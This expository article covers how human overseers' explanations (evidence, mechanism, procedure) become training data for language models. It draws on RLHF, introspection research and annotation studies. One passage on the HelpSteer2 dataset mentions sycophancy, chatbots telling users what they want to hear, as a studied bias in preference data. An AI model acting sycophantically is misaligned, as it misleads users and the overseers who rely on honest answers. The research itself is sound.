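# What Kinds of Explanation Human Overseers Can Supply as Training Signal

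## The three kinds of explanation and how they become training data

An overseer is a person whose judgments of AI outputs developers use to train or check a model. An annotator is an overseer who labels data for pay. A label is a verdict without reasons, and it can be a category such as "spam", a score from one to five, or a preference for one of two outputs. Developers often ask for reasons as well as labels and train models on those reasons. An overseer may mark a passage (evidence), write a sentence on why an answer fails (mechanism), or state a rule for others to apply (procedure). These three kinds of explanation differ in what a person must know to give them and in what a developer can do with them.

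### How labels train a model

In the simplest case, a model trains directly on the labels. A developer who wants a model to recognise abusive comments collects several thousand labelled comments and adjusts the model until its labels match the ones collected.

Chatbots need another method, because a request such as "help me comfort a friend" has many acceptable answers. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they generate answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more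 likely.

The usual reward model rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so the preferred answer need not be good. Lambert points out that a model can learn from a comparison even when both answers are wrong.

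Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the preference pairs. Preference training is now one stage among several. Another stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

### What a label leaves out

Preferences are easy to collect and a powerful training signal. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, cites a 2022 experiment in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

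A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, however long the answers are. Some early projects let annotators rate the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced the ratings to binary choices before fitting the reward model. An annotator may reject an answer because of a false date in the third line, but the label doesn't record that reason. Training on thousands of such labels can tie the reward model's score to something incidental, such as length. *From Weights to Words* (2026) calls binary preferences "informationally sparse" and mentions one remedy, labeling the type of error on short spans of text. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes another, in which the overseer adds a written reason to each comparison so that the reward model relies less on accidental correlations.

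*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models often pick the answer that people preferred but give a flawed critique for it, which a preference alone would not reveal. The models wrote a critique, a text about what is wrong with an output, before choosing between two answers. The test comparisons came from HelpSteer3, which includes critiques by people. The rate of flawed critiques behind correct choices was 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a small open model. In one example, a model chose the better account of the French Revolution for its clear structure and called both accounts factually correct, while the human critic had found historical errors in the other. This mismatch was very rare on mathematics problems. Few invalid derivations end in the right number, whereas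 a blind guess between two answers is right half the time.

The team then rewarded the critique too. A model received nothing for a wrong preference, one point for a right one, and a bonus if the main points of its critique overlapped enough with those of the human critique. Two models trained this way did better than versions trained on preferences alone. The overlap score may be unreliable, since another language model computes it and the team checked it against only 49 hand-labelled examples. Human critiques are also expensive, and most preference datasets don't include them.

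Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of the feedback's language they keep. The methods that keep the most train the model on the task, the full critique and the corrected answer together. Others use the feedback only to decide which outputs to keep as training examples. Process supervision, in which people judge each step of a solution, keeps only a score per step, and a preference keeps only a single number for the whole answer. Keeping more of the language also has a risk, because a model that learns to follow critiques may follow mistaken ones too. Richer data helps only if the reasons in it are sound, and how likely that is depends partly on the kind of reason.

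### Evidence, mechanism and procedure

*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) divides explanations into three kinds. Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, examined the datasets of human explanations that language processing researchers had built, and found that the researchers used the word "explanation" to mean quite different things.

One of his examples is a fact-checking task. The annotator sees two sentences about *No Way Out*, the debut album of the rapper Puff Daddy. The first introduces the album and the second begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". The claim is that the album was released in 1997, and the correct label is "supported". An evidence explanation only points to the two sentences. A mechanism explanation shows how they support the claim: "It" refers to *No Way Out*, and "on July 1, 1997" gives the release date.

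Even this careful account is incomplete. It does not define a year, mention that 1997 is one, or state the rules of logic it uses. Tan therefore uses the term "proximal" mechanisms for the nearest few links of a chain that nobody writes out in full.

His example of procedure comes from a different task, deciding whether a text presents two people as married. The text contains "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen", and the explanation is that the words "and his wife" are between person 1 and person 2. A programmer can turn that into a rule and run it over a million sentences, which nobody could easily do with the account of the album. But the rule is brittle, and would wrongly label Tom and Anna as married in "Tom and his wife visited Anna".

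Each kind of explanation suits a different use. Evidence can serve as a second training target, so the model learns which words matter as well as the label. Mechanism explanations are mostly useful as text that a model imitates or learns from as a correction. Procedures can become either programs that label new data or items in a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that people or models use to score an output. A single critique may contain all three kinds: where the fault is, why it is a fault, and how to fix it.

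*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets, instead sorts explanations by format into highlights, free text and structured text. For example, the statement that a white race dog with the number eight runs on the track contradicts the claim that it runs around its yard. A highlight marks the words that create the contradiction. The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", which adds knowledge that neither sentence contains. Structured explanations follow a prescribed form, such as a chain of facts or a fixed set of inference rules.

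Highlights are the same thing as evidence, but the other categories in the two schemes don't match. The "and his wife" rule belongs to a dataset that Wiegreffe and Marasović list under free text, and Tan also quotes a free-text explanation that contains no mechanism because it only repeats the claim it should explain. Developers need to know the format to store and process the data, but Tan's kinds are the better guide to what the data can teach, though he concedes that the difference between mechanism and procedure can be small in question answering.

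### Why psychologists accept only one of the three

Tan adapted his categories from Tania Lombrozo's 2006 review of the psychology of explanation, *The structure and function of explanations*. Lombrozo uses Aristotle's four "causes", four ways to answer a why-question. The efficient cause is what brought something about, as lightning brings about a forest fire. The final cause is what something is for, as pens are for writing. Young children apply this kind of explanation widely, saying for example that mountains are for climbing, while adults mostly reserve it for artifacts and biological traits. The formal cause is the kind of thing something is. People find it natural to say that a carrot is crunchy because it is a carrot, but not that a car has a radio because it is a car, even when they judge the two properties equally common. The material cause is what a thing is made of.

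In Tan's mapping, mechanism matches the efficient cause. Procedure is related to the formal cause, since the marriage rule describes the form of a sentence about a couple but not why that form indicates marriage. Evidence matches none of the four causes. Final and material causes matter little for labelling. Tan remarks that the final cause of a label might be that someone wants to train a classifier.

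By the psychologists' standard, only a mechanism counts as an explanation. Marking two sentences does not explain how they lead to the verdict. People can also follow a procedure without understanding the mechanism behind it. Tan cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who observed that people can operate a cash machine without understanding how it works.

Psychologists also separate explanation from evidence in ordinary argument, where "evidence" covers more than marked text. Brem and Rips (1995), in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning*, say an explanation is often a causal story, while evidence bears on whether the story is true. An account of how uninterested parents could lead a child to fail at school is such a story, and comparing the children of involved and uninvolved parents would supply evidence for it. In earlier work by Deanna Kuhn, only 66 per cent of college-educated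 participants and 29 per cent of the others offered genuine evidence on this question.

Brem and Rips suspected that people often know the difference between explanation and evidence but lack the facts. They asked ten people what evidence they would give for their opinions, and ten others what the ideal evidence would be if they had access to any information. Genuine evidence made up 35 per cent of the first group's classifiable answers and 58 per cent of the second group's. Their later paper, *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Argument*, concludes that people use explanations as a substitute for missing evidence. An annotator who must give a reason without having the facts is in a similar position, and may write a plausible story instead.

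### Knowing the answer without knowing why

Wilson and Keil (1998), in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation*, argue that a person who can give the right label may not be able to explain it, although collecting reasons along with labels assumes that they can. Most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but few can say in any detail why. Someone who can explain the ignition can also predict what happens when a part of the engine is missing, and perhaps what will go wrong with a lawnmower. Wilson and Keil rank prediction, understanding, explanation and theory in order of increasing depth. People can understand something without being able to explain it. For example, great athletes may execute a move perfectly but fail as coaches because they cannot explain it to a novice.

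The order has exceptions. A fishing crew that could not predict the price of swordfish may still be able to explain it afterwards by pointing to another boat's huge catch. But labelling is a prediction task in the relevant sense, and Tan concludes that annotators need a deeper understanding to explain a mechanism than to supply a label.

It also matters what determines the right answer. In emulation tasks, people's judgment determines it. For example, whether one sentence contradicts another is, for practical purposes, what careful readers agree on. In discovery tasks, the answer depends on facts about the world, and people may predict even the label poorly. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) gives detecting fake reviews and predicting reoffending as examples, and treats emulation and discovery as two ends of a continuum. Medicine has questions at both ends, since doctors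 can judge whether an answer follows a guideline, but only patients' outcomes can show whether the treatment works. Most explanation datasets concern emulation tasks, where annotators at least know the label. People also readily explain wrong labels, which is one of Tan's reasons for doubting that explanations can serve as a gold standard.

### Two distinctions

An annotator who is asked "why is this answer bad?" can give the reason for the answer, meaning what makes the label correct, or the reason for the judgment, meaning what caused them to choose that label. The first is a fact about the task that anyone with the right knowledge can check. The second is a fact about the annotator's mind, and people's reports of such facts can be highly inaccurate. Annotation forms rarely specify which reason the annotator should give.

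Verifying an explanation that another person or a model has written also differs from producing one, and usually looks easier. Wilson and Keil note that people can choose well between competing explanations for reasons that are not obvious even to themselves. Lambert gives a similar intuition for why preference data works, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Scalable oversight, a family of methods for helping people judge outputs they could not judge well unaided, relies heavily on this difference in difficulty.

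Easier does not mean accurate, however. Brem and Rips had 24 students rate the strength of ready-made arguments on a seven-point scale. Mere causal stories averaged 4.13 and genuine evidence 3.86. The difference was only marginally significant, but the students showed no preference for the evidence.

### A rejected medical answer

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot what to take for a sore back. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen with food, and a grader rejects the answer. The label alone could reflect many faults. For example, the answer might be too short, it might not advise seeing a doctor, or ibuprofen might be a bad choice for anyone.

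As evidence, the grader highlights "warfarin" in the question and "ibuprofen" in the answer. The highlights make it unlikely that the answer's length is the problem, but a reader who doesn't know pharmacology still can't tell what is wrong with the pair. As mechanism, she writes that warfarin slows clotting while ibuprofen impairs platelets and irritates the stomach lining, so together they raise the risk of serious bleeding. This explanation leaves out how platelets work and how large the risk is, but it also applies to similar painkillers. As procedure, she writes a rule to reject any answer that recommends, without a warning, an anti-inflammatory painkiller to someone on a blood thinner. A colleague could apply this rule without knowing the reason for it, but would miss every dangerous combination the rule doesn't cover.

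A grader needs to know the drug interaction to explain the mechanism herself. If a model proposes the mechanism in a critique, a grader who could not have written that critique can still confirm it by looking up the two drugs. Without a reference, she can judge only whether the critique sounds right.

The drug interaction is the reason for the answer, but it may not be the reason for her judgment. Perhaps the curt tone of the first line put her off, and she noticed the warfarin only when she had to justify the rejection on the form. What she wrote about the drugs would still be true and useful for teaching a model about them, but it would be a false account of her decision. A developer who trusted that account might be surprised when she approved an equally dangerous answer with a much friendlier tone.

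## What people can report about their decisions and about how things work

The grader in the warfarin example gave a sound medical reason for rejecting an answer, but the answer's curt first line may have prompted the rejection. Since the 1970s, psychologists studying cases like hers have found that people often can't report what caused a decision, and that they overestimate how well they can explain familiar things. A developer who asks graders for reasons may therefore get unreliable accounts of why the graders made a judgment, or unreliable explanations of why an answer is right or wrong.

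### Reports that miss the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) give the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

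In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, memorising the relevant pair doubled how often students gave the target word (here "Tide"), from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never gave the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect.

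To check whether those students were aware of the effect, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio", the number of people who reported an influence divided by the number whom the pairs had influenced. They estimated the second number by counting how many more target answers came from students who had seen the pair than from students who hadn't. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244 per cent across the eight words, so for some words many more people reported an influence than had probably been influenced.

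People also name causes that had no effect. In a third study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

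Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their decisions by judging what would plausibly cause such a response. A stocking's weave, unlike its position on a table, is a plausible reason to like it. If this is right, an outsider with the same general knowledge should explain a decision as well as the person who made it.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction in an experiment. Participants read a job application from a woman who wanted to become a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Their estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects for her intelligence, −0.31 for how much they liked her, and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility. Observers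 who read only a brief description of each fact gave nearly the same estimates, even where the participants were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson thought participants were accurate about intelligence because the culture has clear rules about what counts as a sign of it.

Critics soon argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of the counsellor experiment showed that participants did have some access to their own mental processes. Each of the correlations also rests on only five facts. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. For example, a shopper could truthfully report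 that a pair felt softer without knowing that its position had made it feel that way.

An annotator who sincerely reports that an answer seemed clearer has not told the developer what made it seem clearer. Nisbett and Wilson found this pattern when students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who acted warm in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, though these were essentially the same in both. They said that these traits had made them like him less, but in fact their dislike had lowered their opinion of the traits.

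### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The stocking study shows an influence on a group but cannot show which individual gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

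Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13 per cent of 354 trials, and in at most 26 per cent when switches they identified afterwards are included. In most of the remaining trials, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found that they didn't differ in emotion, detail or confidence from explanations of real choices. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face now in front of them was solemn, so some memory of the real decision could survive.

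*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Both experiments depended on people having no reason to be suspicious. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the switches immediately if they had been asked to look for them. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed that they would have noticed such a switch.

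An annotator who writes a justification after clicking on a preferred answer is in a similar position, because the answer is still on the screen and the annotator can easily find reasons in it. The justification's fluency and detail are therefore poor evidence that it describes how the annotator decided, and may not even show that the annotator clicked on the intended answer.

### Respectable reasons for a biased choice

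People can also have a motive for giving one reason and not another. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) ran six studies of hiring and college admissions in which a candidate's race or gender could sway the choice. Participants justified biased choices by inflating the value of whatever qualification their preferred candidate had. In one study, men comparing a better-educated applicant for a construction job with a more experienced one attached less importance to education when the better-educated applicant was a woman.

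Education and experience are both good reasons to hire someone, so either justification is acceptable on its own. A researcher can detect the bias only by swapping the candidates' qualifications and seeing the stated criterion change. In a 2002 experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner on college admissions, white participants who favoured a black candidate cited non-racial criteria just as much as those who favoured a white one.

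Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that people can form these justifications while weighing the candidates, not only afterwards. Asking annotators for their reasons before their verdict may therefore not remove the problem.

### When people report their decisions accurately

More recent evidence is much more favourable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films. A table described every option on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

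The researchers then estimated how much each attribute had actually mattered from the 100 choices. In the standard model, a home's value is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x places the home on a scale from 0, the lowest possible value of that attribute, to 1, the highest. If sizes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, a home of 2,000 square feet has a size value of 0.5. Each weight w lies between −1 and 1. The difference in value between two homes is multiplied by a number b, which measures how consistently the person picks the home with the higher value. The same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model then converts the result into the probability of choosing one home over the other. The researchers looked for the weights that made each person's recorded choices probable.

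Many people use shortcuts, so one formula doesn't fit everyone. Some consider only one attribute. Others treat all the attributes they care about as equally important, or consider only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues combined these shortcuts into five further models and calculated how probable each of the six was, given a person's choices. The calculation penalises flexible models, which can fit almost anything. They then averaged the weights across the six models, giving more probable models more influence. In tests on simulated decision-makers, the procedure recovered the true weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts in more than 80 per cent of cases.

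For each participant, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. In the studies of homes, 35 or 36 per cent correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, and in the study of films 47 per cent did. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

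The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to forecast the results for homes. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Their forecast for the reports of method, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.

Accurate reports could still come from inference, as Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. To test this, the researchers showed each new participant all 100 choices made by one earlier participant and paid them for accurate guesses about that person's weights. The correlation was lower for these observers than for the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Morris and colleagues consider direct introspection the most plausible explanation, though they can't rule out that people drew on other private knowledge, such as memories of past choices.

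The experimental conditions probably helped. The table named every attribute that could matter, participants made the same kind of choice many times, and the report form listed the same nine attributes. Morris and colleagues say that influences may be less accessible when the options don't present them so explicitly, and that in social choices people may be unwilling to know or admit their biases. The model also can't include a cause that isn't in the table. Because the experimenters shuffled the order of the attributes and the options, the results don't show whether people could have reported a position effect like the one in the stocking study.

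The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. People can often say how much they cared about a feature they deliberately considered, but they often miss an influence they never thought of as a reason. A form that lists accuracy, completeness and length is closer to the table of homes than an empty box with the question "why?" is. But an annotator has to judge a chatbot answer's accuracy herself rather than read it from a table, and she may know that accuracy mattered most to her without noticing that a confident tone made the answer seem accurate.

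The accuracy of individuals' reports also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured explained the difference, including people's ratings of their own capacity for insight. To find reliable annotators, a developer would therefore have to compare each annotator's reports with that annotator's choices instead of relying on self-ratings.

### Knowing how things work

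When a developer wants to know why an answer is correct, the annotator's knowledge of the subject matters more than her ability to observe her own mind. But people are poor judges of whether they know a subject well enough to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this problem the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002).

In their first experiment, graduate students learned a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of what someone at a low, middle or high level would know. They used it to rate how well they understood a long list of devices, including zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Next, they wrote a detailed, step-by-step account of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again. They then answered a diagnostic question, such as how to pick a cylinder lock, and gave another rating. Finally, they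 read an expert's explanation and rated both their earlier and their current understanding.

The ratings fell once people tried to write the explanation. They rose after people read the expert's account, so the participants hadn't simply become more cautious about using the scale. The drop also appeared in experiments with other students and other devices, and when the experimenters warned people that they would have to explain some items.

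Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate their understanding of how things work far more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories, such as a country's capital, how to bake biscuits or the plot of a film. One reason may be that people easily notice when they can't name a capital or recall a step in a recipe. A mechanism has many levels, and someone who understands one level can easily feel that they understand the rest. Visible parts make this worse, because someone looking at a bicycle's chain and pedals may mistake what they can see for what they know.

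In a 2006 study, Rebecca Lawson tested what people knew about bicycles instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge. She asked them to complete a sketch of a bicycle and to pick out the correct positions of the frame, pedals and chain. Many made serious mistakes, such as running the chain around both wheels, which would prevent the bicycle from steering. Even some regular cyclists made errors.

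Expertise only partly protects people from overestimating how well they can explain something. Matthew Fisher and Keil reported in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) that more educated people judged their ability to explain generally familiar topics quite accurately but overestimated their ability on topics from their college major, apparently because they didn't realise how much detail they had forgotten. A degree in pharmacology is good evidence that a grader once learned why two drugs interact, but weaker evidence that she can still explain it without looking it up.

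The illusion also extends to public policy. Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman (2013) asked people to explain step by step how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. The participants then rated their own understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for a position didn't have the same moderating effect. When Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the work in three preregistered studies, explaining the policies again lowered people's ratings of their understanding but didn't make their positions more moderate. Annotators who write out how something works may thus realize that they know less than they thought without changing the labels they give.

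These experiments suggest a precaution for developers who want explanations of how something works. They can have annotators write an explanation before rating their understanding of the topic, and let them decline the task afterwards. Annotators' confidence beforehand is more reliable when the task is to recall a fact or describe a familiar procedure. But people learn a procedure like baking as a series of steps, and someone who recognises rude comments at a glance may never have learned any steps to report.

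### Value judgments without reasons

Many labels express a moral judgment, such as that an answer is offensive or that a chatbot should have refused a request. These judgments may involve no hidden mechanism for people to get wrong, but people can still fail to find a reason for them. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy called this moral dumbfounding in an unpublished study from 2000.

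Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues interviewed 30 students about several stories, including one about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once. The two use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students judged the act wrong. When they mentioned the risk of birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out both. Many dropped one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt concluded that quick intuitions drive many moral judgments and that people look for reasons afterwards.

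Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman disputed this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many participants didn't believe the act would be harmless, and others thought that breaking a moral norm was wrong in itself. Both are reasons, even if the interviewer refused to accept them. When Royzman and colleagues excluded participants who endorsed either one, hardly any dumbfounding was left.

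Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that it produced the judgment. They set a stricter test, in which participants had to mention the reason without prompting, endorse it, and apply it consistently to other cases. Few participants met all three conditions for reasons based on harm, and dumbfounding reappeared.

The dispute matters for annotation forms that offer a menu of reasons. An annotator who finds an answer disturbing may tick "could cause harm" because it is the closest option. A developer could test whether harm guides her judgments by showing her other answers that carry the same risk but don't disturb her. If she approves them, a model trained on her ticks would learn a rule about harm that she doesn't follow. Her verdict could still be a good record of what people find unacceptable.

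### Written reasons in preference data

The same uncertainty affects the written reasons in preference datasets. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released what they believed was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with human-written justifications. Three to five annotators usually compared each pair of chatbot answers. They rated both answers on qualities such as correctness and verbosity, chose the better one, and explained their choice in about 100 words on average.

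To find out what the annotators cared about, Wang and colleagues had a language model check one justification from each of 6,618 pairs for 24 factors. The factors came from a 2023 study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Only 5.9 per cent of the justifications mentioned a stylistic factor, and 1.4 per cent mentioned a sycophantic one, such as agreement with the user's beliefs. Earlier research had found that such factors substantially influence people's judgments. The researchers take the low figures as a sign that their guidelines directed annotators to the substance of the answers.

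"Stylistic" here covers only ten qualities of tone, including friendly, funny, persuasive and authoritative. The researchers counted other aspects of presentation separately, and the annotators mentioned these often. Good writing came up in 38 per cent of the justifications, conciseness in about 20 per cent and structure in 13.5 per cent. The figures therefore suggest that annotators rarely mentioned an answer's tone, not that they ignored how it looked.

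Even for tone, the guidelines could have produced the low figure in two ways. They ranked instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. This ranking may have stopped a friendly tone from influencing annotators' choices, or it may equally have taught them which reasons were acceptable, so that tone still influenced them but they didn't report it. Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave reasons that their culture supplied, and annotators may likewise give reasons that their guidelines supply. Sycophancy may also be rare in the justifications because few of the requests contained an opinion to agree with.

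The order of the answers may have influenced annotators' choices, and this would be especially hard to detect from their written reasons. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of the pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer people read last may have made a stronger impression. The list of 24 factors didn't include position, and the stocking study suggests that few annotators would have mentioned it. Presenting the same pairs in both orders would show whether position affected the choices, without asking annotators for reasons.

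A similar experiment could test whether tone influences annotators' choices without their reporting it. An editor would rewrite one answer in each pair to sound friendlier, keeping its facts, length and layout the same. Each annotator would see either the original pair or the edited one, assigned at random, and write a justification for their choice. If the guidelines keep annotators focused on substance, the friendlier version should win no more often than the original. If tone has an unreported influence, the friendlier version should win more often, but few justifications should mention its tone.

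Suppose 50 of 100 annotators choose the original answer and 60 of another 100 choose the friendlier version. The change in tone has altered about ten choices. If two people in the second group give friendliness as a reason, the awareness ratio is two out of ten, or 20 per cent. The estimate of ten could be too low, because annotators who dislike a friendly tone may cancel out others who like it.

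Repeating the experiment without the list of priorities would show how the guidelines affect annotators. If annotators then mention tone more often but its effect on their choices stays the same, the guidelines had changed only what they wrote. If its effect on their choices also grows, the guidelines had been reducing that effect, as Wang and colleagues believe.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo ran part of such a test with an earlier generation of models in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They prompted models to write more or less assertive answers and compared the errors crowd workers found with those in more careful expert annotations. The crowd workers were more likely to overlook factual errors when the answer was assertive. The study didn't examine written justifications, so its results don't show how often people would have named assertiveness as a reason.

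Tone could influence a choice without appearing in the justification. An annotator who overlooks an error because the answer sounds confident will sincerely write that she chose it for its accuracy. A language model that searches the justifications for mentions of tone will then count her as having judged on substance. Fact-checking the answer would reveal her mistake, but only comparing it with a less assertive version could show that the tone caused it.

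## Asking people to mark the evidence

An annotator who highlights a sentence doesn't have to explain how it influenced her or why it matters, and anyone can check that the sentence is in the text. Highlighting therefore avoids some of the problems of written reasons, but what people highlight depends heavily on how the developer words the request.

### Wording the question

"Why is this review positive?" is too open to produce useful highlights, so researchers ask narrower questions. Tan collected the instructions given to annotators for existing datasets and found that they differ even for film reviews. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) asked for the most important phrases that would tell someone to see the film, and advised annotators not to reread a paragraph in search of more. A 2020 project by Sen and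 colleagues asked for all words that reflect the reviewer's sentiment, which would include praise for the popcorn even though it wouldn't persuade anyone to see the film.

Fact-checking projects usually ask annotators to select whole sentences and check that the evidence is complete. In FEVER, the dataset with the claim about Puff Daddy's album, annotators had to consider whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe or reject the claim. A later dataset of scientific claims also required annotators to drop any sentence that the others made unnecessary. An abstract in that dataset could contain several separate sets of evidence.

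The wording of the instructions determines what a developer can infer from the text that annotators leave unmarked. That text probably doesn't matter if they marked everything relevant, but it may matter a great deal if they marked only the most important parts. For the *ERASER* benchmark, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) combined seven datasets with highlights and hired people to mark all the evidence in some of the texts. Highlights covered about 7 per cent of the text in film reviews under the original instructions and 19 per cent in a sample where people marked everything. For reports of medical trials, the share rose from 1.4 to 4.5 per cent.

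Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, ran a controlled test of how the wording of instructions affects what people mark. They took 100 short film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, told crowd workers the correct label, and had three workers mark the important words in each text. Under four vague instructions, workers marked "words" or "parts" that "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. The differences between these four wordings had no consistent effect. Under a more precise instruction, workers marked a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the label. Two other instructions combined a vague request with examples of either short or long highlights.

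In the film reviews, workers marked 21 per cent of the words under the removal test, between 29 and 38 per cent under the vague instructions, and 45 per cent after seeing long examples. Workers agreed with each other most under the removal test, and examples didn't improve agreement. Most of these findings about agreement did not hold for the common-sense questions. Workers agreed more on those than on the reviews under all the instructions, perhaps because the texts were shorter and the knowledge more widely shared.

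In the removal test, a worker predicts her own confidence, so her answer is a claim about her mind. People can agree on such predictions and still be wrong, as in the crisis counsellor experiment.

Chiang and Lee had to choose their workers by hand for this experiment. In an earlier trial with the common-sense questions, about 17 per cent of submissions from workers with approval ratings above 80 per cent contained no highlights, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject such submissions. The figure was 1.7 per cent for workers rated above 95 per cent, but some of these workers marked only the first word or random punctuation.

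### Labels with nothing to mark

Some labels are correct because the text lacks something. An annotator can justify the label "personal attack" by highlighting an insult, but the label "no personal attack" is correct when there are no insults to highlight. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that annotators had marked about 35 per cent of the words in comments with personal attacks and less than 5 per cent in comments without them.

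Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, faced this problem when they asked people to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. For an irrelevant page, their instructions, which Tan reproduces, asked for a passage showing that the page had nothing to do with the query. Such a passage can show what the page is about, but not that the rest of the page contains nothing useful. Workers could also say that the text had not helped them decide.

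Many faults in chatbot answers are omissions too. If an answer recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin without warning about bleeding, a grader can't highlight the missing warning. She might mark "ibuprofen", the sentence after it, or the whole answer. Training a model on the highlight alone would not teach it whether the marked words were false or only incomplete.

### How far annotators agree

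Zaidan and colleagues compared four annotators and counted two highlights as matching if they overlapped at all. The least thorough annotator marked about 5 phrases per review and the most thorough about 11. The most thorough annotator also marked 80 per cent of the phrases the least thorough one had chosen, but only 40 per cent of her own phrases had a match. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how much to mark.

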